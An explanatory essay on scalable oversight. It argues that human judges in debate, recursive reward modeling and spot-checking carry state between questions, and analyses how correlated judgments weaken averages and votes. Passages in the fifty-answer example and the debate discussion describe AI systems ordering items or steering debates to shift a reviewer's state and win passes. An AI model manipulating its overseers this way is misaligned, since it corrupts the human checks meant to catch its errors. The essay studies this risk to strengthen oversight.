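# Are human overseers stateless, and what breaks in debate, recursive reward modeling and spot-checking if they are not

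## What it means to treat a human judge as stateless

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems whose work people cannot fully check, which may be because it is too long, arrives too fast, or requires more skill than the checker has. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) uses the example of a legal contract. A misplaced comma can cost millions, so every passage has to be right, but paying an expert to read the whole document to produce one training label is far too expensive. The same difficulty arises in software. At OpenAI, an AI reviewer now looks at every internal pull request (a proposed change to a shared codebase), according to *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, 2025), a talk on how human checking can keep up with the code that models write.

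The proposed remedies all reduce the human attention needed. AI systems do most of the checking, and a person answers a few questions on which the rest depends. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) rates oversight schemes by how few bits of an argument the judge has to read.

Much of the theory treats the human judge as stateless, meaning that answering one question leaves the judge in exactly the same condition for the next. Real people carry things over between questions, such as a memory of the last case, a standard that has become stricter or looser, some trust or distrust of the system, and tiredness. How much this matters depends on where a scheme asks a human questions and what it assumes about the answers.

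### Where the human comes in

In debate, two AI systems argue over whether a piece of work is correct, and each round narrows the dispute. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a large code change written by one system. The other system attacks a single function, then one step inside that function, then the behaviour of one library, until they are arguing about which version of the library runs in production. A human judge can check that quickly without understanding the whole change. The judge rules only on this final sub-claim, and the ruling decides which system earns the reward.

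Recursive reward modeling builds on ordinary reward modeling, in which people give feedback on a system's outputs, a reward model learns to predict their judgments, and the system trains against the reward model's scores. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) proposed repeating this process in layers. People first train an assistant on simple tasks, and the assistant then helps them evaluate a more capable system. For example, to train a system that writes fantasy novels, a person would judge drafts with help from assistants that summarise the plot and check the grammar. People give feedback at every layer, on the assistants as well as on the novel-writing system.

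In spot-checking, the simplest of the schemes, people examine a sample of outputs and draw conclusions about the rest. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) applies it to labels assigned by AI judges, with people labelling a random 5 to 15 percent of the items. Its stress tests give the AI judges a bias, correlated errors and a shared blind spot, and the statistical guarantee holds in all of them because it depends on the human audits. The human auditor has to decide, again and again, whether anything is wrong with an item. The *Cognitive Science* agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) warns that nearly all the material an auditor sees may be fine, which makes it hard to stay attentive.

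### The assumption, written down

Theory papers represent the human as an oracle, a box that an algorithm may consult in a single step without seeing how it works. The simplest human oracle is a fixed function from questions to yes or no, so the same question gets the same answer every time. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) still use this version in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*. They also say that all earlier debate theory treats human judgment as a black box and that progress requires relaxing this assumption. Their reason is a limit they prove on what any protocol can do under that assumption, and it is unrelated to memory.

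A softer version allows for chance. Geoffrey Irving, writing for UK AISI in May 2025, models the human as

H: X → ΔY

Here X is the set of questions, Y is the set of possible answers, and ΔY is the set of probability distributions over those answers. H maps each question to a distribution, and the judge's answer is a sample from it. H can therefore represent a person who would say "yes" to some question seven times in ten. But the question is H's only input, so the distribution can't depend on the time of day or on the question that came just before.

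The arrow alone does not specify whether separate responses are independent. Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2023) had already defined each response of a stochastic oracle as an independent random variable. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, specify that this independence holds even when the same query is repeated, so the hundredth answer to a question does not depend on the other ninety-nine.

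The protocols make use of this. In one example from the 2023 paper, a review of studies on caffeine and learning, the first AI system estimates a three-in-four chance that a human would call a certain study flawed. If the second system objects, the question goes to human raters, and the first system wins if the share who call the study flawed is close enough to three quarters. That share is good evidence only if each answer is independent of the others.

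Put together, the two parts of the assumption fit on one line. Write xₜ for the t-th query and yₜ for the answer to it:

Pr[yₜ = y | x₁, y₁, …, xₜ₋₁, yₜ₋₁, xₜ] = H(xₜ)(y)

The left side is the chance of answer y given everything the judge has seen and said so far. The right side is the chance of y given only the current query. Later queries may still depend on earlier answers, but the judge's response to a query may depend only on that query. If the equation holds, shuffling a fixed list of questions does not change the odds of any given set of answers, which anyone can test.

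A query here means one question together with the material that the judge sees alongside it, excluding the judge's earlier history. If that whole history counted as part of the question, every judge would be stateless by definition and the assumption would be useless. The 2023 protocols also need the narrower definition, because their efficiency depends on short queries and the AI systems must be able to predict how a human would answer a query from the query itself.

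Treating the judge as stateless is a defensible simplification. In the 2023 protocols, the number of human questions per debate does not grow with the length of the computation under dispute, and a scheme could send each question to a different person. Memory would then have little effect. But training takes a great many debates, and the same raters may judge several of them. When the required expertise is rarer, fewer people can judge, so each person returns more often. UK AISI's alignment team lists the design of human adjudication during training as an open problem.

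*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) suggests making a computation tolerate human error by rephrasing a question, or by asking several people and taking the majority answer. A stateless judge would answer a rephrased question afresh, but a person who recognises the question may repeat their first answer, so redundancy gives less protection than it seems to.

Designers can make AI participants stateless instead of having to assume that they are. One protocol in the UK AISI post uses a copy of a debater as a classifier and resets the copy from a snapshot before every question. In the 2023 paper, deleting earlier messages from a language model's context provides independent copies of the model. UK AISI accepts that experimenters cannot fully reproduce such snapshots with human debaters, and the same is surely true of human judges. Some AI judges now keep a memory between cases, however,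 and *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) warns that this memory can preserve mistakes from one case to the next and carry one user's standards over into another context.

### A judge with state

The smallest repair is to give H a second input and a rule for updating it:

yₜ ~ H(xₜ, sₜ)

sₜ₊₁ = U(sₜ, xₜ, yₜ, fₜ)

In the first line, the judge draws an answer from a distribution that depends on the query and on a state s, which stands for whatever the judge carries over: memory, tiredness, standards, expectations and trust. In the second line, the state after each query depends on the previous state, the item, the judge's answer and any feedback f, such as word that the answer was wrong. Often there is no feedback and f is empty. The starting state s₁ is whatever the judge brings to the first query. This is an illustrative extension of Irving's notation rather than a published model of human judges, and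 psychology will not provide a neat formula for U, but the notation helps us locate the possible failures.

State will matter more for some questions than for others. A judge's answer to seven times eight doesn't depend on the previous item. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) separates crisp tasks, where success is verifiable and experts reliably agree, from fuzzy ones, which lack clear criteria. s can change the answer to a fuzzy question much more easily, and fuzzy questions are a large part of the reason for having a human in the loop.

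A stateful judge can also look stateless to anyone who examines the answers one at a time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a judge is in a strict mood half the time and a lenient mood the other half, and passes a certain borderline item with probability 0.3 when strict and 0.7 when lenient. A single answer is then a pass with probability 0.5, like a coin toss. But if the judge is asked twice within one mood and has forgotten the first answer, the two answers agree with probability 0.3² + 0.7² = 0.58, while two coin tosses agree with probability 0.5. The state therefore shows up in the correlation between answers, which a count of passes and fails doesn't measure.

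### Fifty answers in a row

A judge can depart from the stateless model to different degrees, and one example can show all of them. A reviewer reads 50 answers that an AI system has written to questions about employment law and marks each one pass or fail. The thirtieth answer is borderline because it gives the right rule but leaves out an exception. The percentages below are invented to illustrate the mechanism.

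A stateless judge passes the borderline answer with probability 60 percent, whether it comes first or last and whether the answer before it was brilliant or dreadful. The theory papers assume this kind of judge.

When a judge drifts with time alone, the state is the number of items judged so far. Suppose the reviewer tires and grows more lenient, so that the borderline answer would pass 60 percent of the time in first position and 70 percent in last. Its chances now depend on its position, but not on how the other 49 answers are arranged. If the drift is the same in every session, the verdicts are still independent of one another once the positions are known. A random order would then give no answer an advantage on average.

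**Dependence on what came before.** The judge's state can also depend on the earlier items. If the twenty-ninth answer was hopeless, the thirtieth looks better by comparison and passes 70 percent of the time; if the twenty-ninth was excellent, the thirtieth passes 50 percent of the time. Predicting the verdict then requires knowing the sequence of earlier answers, not just the item's position. The influence may also build up slowly. A reviewer who has seen 25 sound answers in a row has reason to expect another. *Confirmation bias* (2025) treats a similar situation as a challenge for oversight, in which judges can see the output of an AI system that they know is usually, but not always, right. Leike and colleagues described a related habit in 2018. People who train an agent by giving it rewards directly often let those rewards depend on how the agent currently behaves, so the same action can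 earn a different reward later.

Whoever chooses the order of the answers can steer the reviewer's state. Suppose the reviewer from the last case is equally likely to see a hopeless or an excellent answer just before a borderline one. The borderline answer's pass rate then averages (70 + 50) / 2 = 60 percent, the same as with a stateless reviewer, so an audit of averages would find nothing wrong. But if the AI system chooses the order and puts a hopeless answer before every borderline one, borderline answers pass 70 percent of the time. The system doesn't need to plan to manipulate anyone, since training that rewards passes will favour whatever ordering produces them.

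In the notation above, a random sequence exposes a scheme to the average of H(x, s) over the states that occur, while a chosen sequence exposes it to the worst state the chooser can bring about, which can be far worse than the average. Steerable state therefore deserves its own grade, even though the judge works the same way in both cases, and laboratory measurements of order effects under random order may understate the problem.

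The schemes differ in how much control they give the AI over what the human sees. Debaters pick the sub-claim that reaches the human and write the arguments around it. In recursive reward modeling, the assistant decides what goes into the summary. Random spot-checks stop the system under review from choosing which items the reviewer sees, although it still wrote all of them. Holland and colleagues raise a similar worry when they remark that an oversight interaction may verify the right proposition and still influence later judgments, but their formal analysis is about how much hidden information a debater can slip into a transcript. The UK AISI post raises a related concern, that trained debaters might steer the questions themselves towards unusual cases where human judgment is poor. A debater who can influence the judge's state has another option, because the right preparation can change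 the judge's answer to an ordinary question.

### Errors that are not state

Writers on oversight usually classify human error as random or systematic. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, expect random errors to average out over the course of training, which leaves systematic error as the concern. Errors caused by a judge's state fit neither category well. They can change from one hour to the next, so they are not constant, but they can also push many neighbouring answers in the same direction, so they need not average out as independent errors do.

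A stateless judge can still be noisy or biased. If the reviewer passes the borderline answer 60 percent of the time, and each decision is independent of the others, H already covers that. A reviewer who fails every answer written in a breezy tone is wrong but also stateless, because the bias never changes. Irving's proposal to tolerate an unknown fraction of wrong answers deals with errors of this fixed kind. Such a bias may do more damage than any amount of tiredness, but it needs a different remedy.

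Disagreement between people is the easiest thing to confuse with state. Two reviewers who apply different standards are two different functions, H₁ and H₂, and each may be stateless. Suppose half the reviewers in a pool are always strict and the other half are always lenient. If one reviewer, picked at random, answered the question twice, the two answers would agree 58 percent of the time, just as they did for the single moody judge above. Pooled answers therefore can't distinguish the two cases, and doing so requires repeated judgments by the same person on the same item after different histories.

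## What correlated judgments do to averages, votes and error bounds

Correlated answers matter because oversight schemes rarely rely on a single human answer. Their designers average many answers or take a majority vote, and expect the errors to cancel. Independent errors cancel at a known rate, but errors that come from a judge's state can cancel much more slowly, and sometimes the average converges on the wrong value.

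### What independence buys

Suppose a judge gives n yes-or-no answers to the same kind of query. Each answer is "yes" with probability p, and no answer depends on any other. Write ȳ for the share of yeses. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that this share lands far from p:

Pr[|ȳ − p| ≥ ε] ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²)

Because n is in the exponent, the chance of a large error falls quickly as n grows. With 185 answers, we can estimate p to within ten percentage points with 95 percent confidence, whatever p is.

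Brown-Cohen and colleagues use a Chernoff bound, a close relative of Hoeffding's, throughout their proof that debate can work with a judge whose answers are partly random. They state the bound for independent answers, so it does not cover a judge whose tenth answer depends on the ninth.

Independence also makes majority votes more reliable. Under Condorcet's jury theorem (1785), if voters decide independently and each is right more often than not, the majority's chance of being right rises toward certainty as the group grows. If eleven independent voters are each right 70 percent of the time, their majority is right about 92 percent of the time.

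Debate theory also relies on independent repeats. In the protocol for partly random judges, a true claim wins at least three times in five (the completeness guarantee) and a false claim wins at most two times in five (the soundness guarantee). Those error rates are too high for deployment, but Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that repeating the protocol and taking the majority outcome widens the gap, and that enough independent repeats make the error arbitrarily small.

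### When each judgment leans on the last

In the simplest model of a judge influenced by the last judgment, the judge repeats the previous answer with probability ρ and otherwise considers the query afresh. The correlation between neighbouring answers is then also ρ, where 0 means that one answer doesn't help to predict the next and 1 means that they always match. Answers two places apart have correlation ρ², and answers three places apart have correlation ρ³, so the influence soon fades.

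Statisticians express the damage as an effective sample size, the number of independent judgments that would give the same precision as the correlated ones. For this judge it is approximately

n(1 − ρ) / (1 + ρ)

Only about n(1 − ρ) of the n answers are fresh, and the rest are copies. The judge repeats some fresh judgments more than others, so one might count once in the average and another four times. These uneven weights make the average less precise than even weights would, which accounts for the division by 1 + ρ.

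At ρ = 0.03, 100 answers have an effective sample size of 94, a loss of about 6 percent that few people would bother to correct. At ρ = 0.5, the effective sample size is 33, a loss of about two thirds.

Error bounds can still be proved under this kind of dependence. *A short operator proof of Hoeffding inequalities for Markov chains* (Kachaiev, 2026) gives a compact proof of a result from *Hoeffding's lemma for Markov Chains and its applications to statistical learning* (2018). A Markov chain is a process whose next step depends only on its current state. For such a chain, Hoeffding's bound has the same form, but its exponent is multiplied by (1 − λ)/(1 + λ), where λ measures how strongly the state at one step predicts the next. For the copying judge, λ equals ρ. The 185 answers needed for ten-point accuracy rise to 196 at ρ = 0.03 and 554 at ρ = 0.5. No better factor holds in general, because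 a copying judge who says yes half the time attains this one for small errors.

For other judges, λ can be much larger than the correlation between the answers. If a mood lasts all afternoon but shifts each answer only slightly, λ is close to 1 even though neighbouring answers are almost uncorrelated. A low correlation between neighbouring answers is therefore weak evidence that the sample is nearly as good as an independent one.

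Dependence can even make the average more precise. If the judge tends to follow a yes with a no, ρ is negative and the errors of neighbouring answers partly cancel. At ρ = −0.1, 100 answers count as about 122 independent ones under the formula. But a person whose item happens to come after a good one is still more likely to get a no.

### When all the judgments share one state

Now suppose the reviewer arrives in some state and stays in it for all n answers. Every pair of answers has correlation ρ, however far apart the two are. If σ² is the variance of a single answer, the variance of the average is

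Var(ȳ) = (σ²/n) × [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

Independent answers would give σ²/n, and the bracket is the price of sharing a state. Dividing n by the bracket gives the effective sample size:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The bracket grows with n, which limits how much extra judgments help. With ρ = 0.05, 100 judgments are worth about 17 independent ones, and 1,000 are worth just under 20. The total can never exceed 1/ρ, which is 20 here. If a judge only copies the previous answer now and then, the same correlation of 0.05 between neighbours would leave 100 judgments worth about 90. The results differ because the correlation fades with distance in the second case but not in the first, and comparing neighbouring answers can't show which case applies.

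For the reviewer with two moods, whose pass rates were 0.3 and 0.7, ρ is 0.16, so the effective number of independent judgments can't exceed about six. The limit exists because answers given in one mood sample only that mood. The average of a million such answers settles near 30 percent or near 70 percent, rather than near the reviewer's true long-run rate of 50 percent. Hoeffding's bound fails here, because the chance of missing the long-run rate by nearly 20 points rises towards certainty as the number of answers grows.

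Correlation reduces the effective number of judgments only among those that share a state. A hundred judgments spread over 20 sessions of five, with an unrelated state in each session, count as about 83 independent judgments at ρ = 0.05.

The algebra is the same whether one judge gives all the answers in one mood or several judges answer under the same influence. Clemen and Winkler (1985) found in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* that a set of sources with related errors is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones, and that the value of each additional source can fall very rapidly.

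*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested a panel of nine AI models from seven families. Each model decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the majority view of 100 human annotators counted as the right answer. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine votes equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones, and adding more similar models could not raise that above 2.6. The panel's majority was right 72 percent of the time, while independent voters with the same individual error patterns were predicted to be right about 94 percent of the time. When all nine models agreed, they were still wrong about 9 percent of the time.

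Kohli also estimated that ten human annotators are equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones. However reassuring that looks by comparison, it is no evidence about state, because the estimate came from drawing ten labels separately for each item out of the pool of 100. Drawing labels this way scrambles whatever an individual annotator carried from one item to the next, so any correlation in the estimate comes from items that mislead many people at once.

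Ignoring the correlation can also change conclusions. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, used ten AI judges whose errors had an average correlation of 0.21, which made them equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. Treating every vote as a separate observation understated the variance of the average by a factor of 2.85. They then ran a standard significance test on many small sets of items, once pooling the votes and once counting each item as a single observation. In 28 percent of the sets from one category, only the pooled test found a significant difference. In two other categories, this happened in at most 2 percent of the sets, so the size of the problem varies a lot with the material.

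Bowkis and colleagues worry about the same mistake at a larger scale. Ten research papers may each suggest that an AI system is not secretly pursuing goals of its own. If all ten rest on one doubtful assumption, anyone who counts them as ten independent findings will be far too confident. They argue that debate and recursive reward modeling have no satisfactory way to combine such correlated findings.

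### Why votes are harder to predict than averages

For an average, the correlations between pairs of answers determine the variance, so a single effective sample size summarizes their effect. The effect on a majority vote is harder to summarize. Suppose eleven people vote on a claim after reading the same debate transcript, and the transcript makes all of them 90 percent accurate half the time and 50 percent accurate the other half. Each voter is right 70 percent of the time overall. The majority is almost always right with a helpful transcript and right half the time with an unhelpful one, so overall it is right about 75 percent of the time. Adding more voters would not raise that figure. The eleven votes improve on a single voter's accuracy by five percentage points, whereas independent votes would have improved on it by 22.

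In this example the correlation between any two votes is about 0.19, which gives an effective sample size of 3.8. The eleven voters still do worse as a group than three independent voters at 70 percent accuracy, who would be right 78 percent of the time.

Other shared states with the same average accuracy and nearly the same correlation lead to quite different results. All the figures below come from this simple model, not from measurements.

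| Accuracy of each voter | Majority of 11 is right | Majority of a huge group is right |
|---|---|---|
| Always 70%, votes independent | 92% | 100% |
| 90% half the time, 50% otherwise | 75% | 75% |
| 80% four times in five, 30% otherwise | 81% | 80% |
| 98% one time in three, 56% otherwise | 77% | 100% |

A very large group's accuracy depends on how often the shared state lowers individual accuracy to one half or below. If voters remain slightly better than chance, a large enough group will still reach the right answer. But when the state makes most voters wrong, adding voters makes a wrong verdict more likely. In the row with 80 and 30 percent, majority accuracy peaks at 13 voters and then falls slightly as the group grows.

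Philosophers have studied this problem through jury theorems. Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, object that Condorcet's independence assumption is unrealistic for courtrooms and many expert panels. Jurors who all see the same evidence are independent given that evidence, but not given the truth, because misleading evidence misleads the whole jury. A shared state has the same effect as shared evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* entry describes results in which the best group is small, or in which even a very large group remains fallible.

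The AI panels also behave this way. In experiments by Hossain and colleagues, three strong models from different companies had an effective size of only 1.4, and their majority was right 93.3 percent of the time. A mixed panel of eleven had an effective size of 3.8 but was right slightly less often, 91.5 percent of the time, mainly because it included weaker judges. Hossain and colleagues also found that when errors are concentrated in a small group of judges, the measured correlation can fall while the majority becomes less reliable. Bowkis and colleagues note, about research findings, that a group can be dependent as a whole even when no two of its members are correlated. The correlation alone is therefore not enough to determine how far to trust a majority, and majorities have to be checked against known answers.

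### When the judge drifts

When judgments drift, for example because a reviewer grows more lenient, an error bound still holds under extremely weak assumptions, but it applies to a different quantity.

Let pₜ be the chance that the t-th answer is "yes", given the current query and everything that has happened so far. Let yₜ be 1 if the answer is yes and 0 if it is no. The difference yₜ − pₜ is the surprise in that answer. Given the past, the surprise is zero on average, simply because pₜ is the correct probability. Its possible values are also never more than 1 apart. A running total of such surprises is a martingale, which means that whatever has happened up to now, the expected change at the next step is zero. The Azuma–Hoeffding inequality extends Hoeffding's bound to martingales with limited steps. Writing p̄ for the average of p₁ to pₙ, it gives

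Pr[|ȳ − p̄| ≥ ε] ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²)

The right-hand side of the bound is the same as for independent answers, even if the judge has a perfect memory and an AI system picks each query after seeing the previous answer.

The catch is p̄. It is the average of the judge's actual probabilities, after all the tiring, copying and changing of standards. A stateless judge's chance of saying yes would instead stay at some value p*. The total error therefore has two parts:

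ȳ − p* = (ȳ − p̄) + (p̄ − p*)

More judgments always shrink ȳ − p̄, but whether they shrink p̄ − p* depends on how the state behaves. With the copying judge, p̄ fluctuates around p* and soon converges to it. With the two-mood reviewer, p̄ is 20 points too low or too high within any one mood, but these errors cancel over many moods. In both cases correlation reduces precision, and a large enough sample spread over enough separate states restores it.

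Averaging doesn't cancel drift that always goes in the same direction. The tiring reviewer's pass rate for borderline answers climbs from 60 to 70 percent over a session of 50. If the climb is steady and every answer is borderline, p̄ is 65 percent in every session. After 200 sessions, or 10,000 judgments, the observed pass rate will lie within two points of 65 percent with probability above 99.9 percent. A fresh reviewer would have passed 60 percent. The confidence interval is valid for p̄, but the rate we want is the fresh reviewer's. Adjusting the effective sample size can't correct for this, because drift has changed what is being measured.

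Drift may hardly matter for small samples. With 100 judgments, the typical sampling error is about five points, as large as the drift. With 10,000 judgments, it falls to about half a point, and almost all of the remaining error is drift. Ignoring drift therefore matters most in large annotation projects.

Drift can make judgments more accurate. Someone who learns the task as they go may be closer to the truth at the fiftieth answer than at the first, in which case the fresh judge is the wrong standard. We can't tell from the inequality which standard is better. Drift is also harmless in some uses of the data. If two AI systems' outputs are spread evenly through the session, and drift raises both pass rates equally, the difference between them is still correct. But drift does distort a comparison between a pass rate and a fixed number.

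Both problems also affect reward models. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the usual training objective as a sum with one term for each human comparison, based on a model that assumes all annotators share a single preference mechanism. Liu and colleagues warn that confidence estimates for reward models have to allow for dependence between comparisons. If the comparisons are correlated but come from many unrelated sessions, the fitted scores can still be centred on the right values, with error bars that are too narrow. If the annotators' standards drift, the scores converge on a blend of earlier and later standards that may not match any annotator's standards at any one time.

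## How the previous item changes the next judgment

The harm from correlated judgments depends on how strongly each judgment affects the next, and in which direction. Researchers have looked for this effect in people who label text, answer surveys, decide asylum cases and call baseball pitches. It is often small on average, but it can reach ten percentage points or more on borderline items, and it raises some judgments and lowers others.

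### Three mechanisms

The employment-law reviewer judged a borderline answer more harshly after an excellent one and more kindly after a hopeless one. This effect, called contrast, makes neighbouring judgments negatively correlated, meaning that high scores tend to be followed by low ones.

Assimilation instead pulls a score toward the previous one. A reviewer who has just given an answer 80 out of 100 may score the next one by starting from 80 and adjusting. *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, 2017) describes this as anchoring on one's own previous score. If the reviewer mostly notices what the two answers have in common, the adjustment is too small, and neighbouring scores are positively correlated.

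The gambler's fallacy is the belief that a run of identical results is due to end. In *Decision Making Under the Gambler's Fallacy*, Chen, Moskowitz and Shue (2016) trace it to people underestimating how often streaks occur by chance. Their slides on an earlier version of the work compare two series of 21 coin flips, one of the kind people imagine and one real. The imagined series never shows the same side more than twice in a row, while the real one contains five heads in a row and, a little later, five tails. A reviewer who believes that about half of all answers deserve to pass, and who has just passed four in a row, expects the fifth to fail. This expectation also produces a negative correlation between consecutive judgments.

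We therefore can't tell from a negative correlation alone whether contrast or the gambler's fallacy caused it. Contrast depends on how good the previous item seemed, whereas the gambler's fallacy depends on the verdict it received. Suppose a mediocre answer narrowly passes just before a borderline one is judged. Contrast would help the borderline answer, because it looks better than the mediocre one, but the gambler's fallacy would hurt it, because the reviewer thinks a second pass in a row is less likely.

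A correlation of zero does not prove that judges are stateless. If half of a group shows contrast and the other half shows equally strong assimilation, the two effects cancel in the pooled data even though the previous item influenced everyone.

### Choices between two labels

Mathur and colleagues analysed existing datasets labelled by workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. In one task, called textual entailment, the workers decided whether one sentence follows from another. In another, they read descriptions of two events and said which happened first. The entailment items came in batches of 20 and the event items in batches of 10, and ten workers labelled each batch.

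The test was a regression of each label on the one before it:

Yₜ = β₀ + β₁Yₜ₋₁ + β₂G + η

Here Yₜ is the worker's label for the current item, Yₜ₋₁ is their label for the previous item, G is an expert's label for the current item, and η is random noise. If workers respond only to the current item, β₁ should be zero. A positive β₁ suggests assimilation, and a negative one suggests contrast or the gambler's fallacy. For binary labels, Mathur and colleagues used the logistic version of this model, in which the coefficients describe changes in log odds. They also controlled for how often each worker answered "true" overall.

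Among workers who agreed with the experts at least 60 percent of the time, β₁ was −0.169 for entailment and −0.567 for event ordering. For an item that workers would call "true" about half the time, the event-ordering coefficient implies about a 57 percent chance of "true" after a "false" and 43 percent after a "true", a gap of 14 points. The entailment coefficient implies a gap of 4 points. For a clear item that workers call "true" 95 percent of the time, even the event-ordering gap is less than 3 points.

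Careless workers can hide the effect by clicking the same label throughout a batch, which produces a perfect positive correlation. When Mathur and colleagues left such workers out, without requiring any particular accuracy, the coefficients were −0.192 and −0.511. With everyone included, the event-ordering coefficient in their table is +0.198, which is not statistically significant, although they describe it in the text as small and negative. Constant clicking would explain why including everyone changed the sign.

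Mathur and colleagues leave open whether contrast or the gambler's fallacy explains the negative coefficients. For event ordering, the gambler's fallacy seems more natural. Contrast would require one pair of events to set a high standard for the next, which is hard to see here because a pair is no better when the first-mentioned event happened first than when it happened second.

Previous decisions also affect professionals with more at stake. Chen, Moskowitz and Shue studied judges ruling on refugees' asylum claims, loan officers reviewing applications, and Major League Baseball umpires calling pitches. In all three settings, a decision in one direction made the next more likely to go the other way, for reasons unrelated to the merits.

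Chen and colleagues argue that the gambler's fallacy best explains this pattern. The pattern was stronger after longer streaks, as we would expect if people become surer that a run must end. It was also stronger among decision-makers who were less experienced or had more moderate tendencies, when successive cases were similar or close together in time, and when people had less incentive to be accurate. The researchers judged that quotas, learning and a wish to treat all parties fairly fit the evidence less well.

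They could not fully rule out contrast, however, and it would also explain most of these patterns. A long streak of strong applications would raise the bar more than a single one, and a recent, similar case is the easiest to compare with. The evidence is therefore stronger against quotas and fairness as explanations than against contrast. Whichever explanation is right, the finding counts against the stateless model, because the decision-makers were professionals doing their ordinary jobs. It also suggests that experience and incentives can reduce the problem.

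### Ratings on a scale

Mathur and colleagues found an effect of the opposite sign when workers rated machine translations. The workers used a 100-point slider to rate how much of a reference translation's meaning the machine's version had preserved. At least 15 workers rated each of 12 batches of 100 sentence pairs. To allow for generous and harsh raters, the researchers measured every score in standard deviations from that worker's own average. They had no expert scores to use as a control, so they used the average score from many workers instead.

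The coefficient β₁ was 0.030 for workers who passed the quality checks comfortably, 0.037 for a middling group, and 0.192 for workers whose scores had been bad enough for rejection. These figures come from a linear model, so their sizes aren't comparable with the logistic coefficients for two-way labels. Their positive sign suggests assimilation, although workers who scored generously for several items in a row would produce the same sign without anchoring on the last score.

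The rejected workers' scores also followed translation quality much less closely, with a β₂ of 0.256 against 0.741 for the good workers. People who get little information from an item may rely more on whatever was already on their mind. If so, this matters for scalable oversight, where people judge material they can only partly evaluate. But the rejected workers may simply have been careless, and a conscientious judge who finds the material too difficult could behave quite differently.

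Among the good workers, the coefficient fell from 0.044 in the first third of a batch to 0.032 in the second and 0.015 in the last. Mathur and colleagues suggest that people need time to settle on how to use the scale. The rejected workers showed no such improvement.

A coefficient of 0.030, taken as a correlation between neighbouring answers, would reduce the effective sample size by only about 6 percent. But Mathur and colleagues also found that translations scored higher after a high-rated sentence than after a low-rated one. In scores from a single worker, the gap was 0.18 standard deviations. Averaging several workers' scores for each sentence would normally remove individual errors, yet the gap was still 0.14 with five workers, 0.13 with ten and 0.12 with fifteen.

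Averaging failed because all fifteen workers who rated a batch saw it in the same order. If a translation came after a very good one, all their scores shifted in the same direction. In the last section's terms, the workers shared a state for that item. Averaging could remove only the part of the effect specific to each worker, such as the effect of having scored the previous sentence higher than the others did.

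A rough calculation supports this account. The regression controls for the current sentence's average score, which removes most of what the workers share, so it mainly measures the private part. If scores follow a bell curve, the averages of the top and bottom thirds differ by about 2.2 standard deviations. Multiplying that by 0.030 gives a private gap of about 0.07, close to the 0.06 that disappeared when Mathur and colleagues averaged fifteen workers.

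The remaining 0.12 may overstate the influence of order. The twelve fixed batches contain only about 1,200 pairs of adjacent translations, however many people rate them, and the translations that happened to follow good ones may really have been slightly better. By a rough estimate, chance in the shuffle would typically produce a gap of about 0.05 in either direction. So 0.12 is reasonable evidence of a shared order effect, but weaker evidence than tens of thousands of individual ratings would suggest.

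If order does shift scores, whoever sets the order can manipulate them. Mathur and colleagues point out that a batch could in theory inflate one translation system's score by always showing its output right after a good translation, or deflate it by always showing it after a bad one. When the order is random, each system's output follows a mix of good and bad translations, so its average score over many sentences is accurate. The scores of individual sentences remain biased, and people use those scores to train automatic metrics. Giving every worker a different random order would turn the bias into noise that averages out.

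The best ordering for a manipulator depends on whether raters' judgments shift toward the previous item or away from it. The AI system in the employment-law example gained by putting hopeless answers before borderline ones, but with these translation raters it would have gained by putting excellent translations before borderline ones.

Ratings of emotion in news headlines showed no reliable effect. Workers scored each headline for six emotions and for how positive or negative it was. The pooled coefficient was −0.03, and it shrank to an insignificant −0.01 among workers whose ratings agreed reasonably well with the experts'. Mathur and colleagues note that six other ratings came between two ratings of the same emotion, which may have given the influence time to fade. The dataset was also small, at 1,000 ratings per emotion.

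### Question order and runs of similar texts

A judge often answers several questions about the same item, and an earlier question can affect a later answer. Survey researchers have studied this for decades. *Annotation Sensitivity* (Kern, Eckman and colleagues, 2023) cites Schuman and Presser's *Questions and Answers in Attitude Surveys* among the works showing that both the wording and the order of questions can change the answers, and adds that opinion questions are more susceptible than factual ones. Wording is part of the query, so only the effect of order conflicts with the stateless model.

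Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Labeling Through Social Science Insights*, applied this idea to data labelling by testing how the structure of a hate-speech task changed the labels. Kern and colleagues report that annotators who chose a label on a single screen called 41.3 percent of tweets hate speech and 40.0 percent offensive. With two screens, the figures were 46.6 and 35.4 percent when the hate-speech question came first, and 39.3 and 33.8 percent when the offensiveness question came first.

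Kern and colleagues describe the last result as the converse of the one before it, which is puzzling, because the share of offensive tweets was lower when the offensiveness question came first. The task's design probably explains this. According to *Improving Label Collection Through Social Science Insights* (Eckman, Beck and colleagues, 2022), annotators asked about hate speech first saw the offensiveness question only if they answered "no", and those asked about offensiveness first saw the hate speech question only if they answered "yes". If the percentages count final labels, 33.8 percent is the share of tweets that annotators called offensive but not hateful, and the share they called offensive at all would be 33.8 plus 39.3, or 73.1 percent.

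This design also let annotators skip a question by calling a tweet hateful when hate speech came first, or inoffensive when offensiveness came first. Survey respondents sometimes give wrong answers to shorten a survey. If annotators did the same, the hate-speech share would have risen in the first version and fallen in the second. The 7.3-point difference in hate-speech labels between the two orders may therefore be due as much to skipping questions as to the influence of an earlier question on a later answer.

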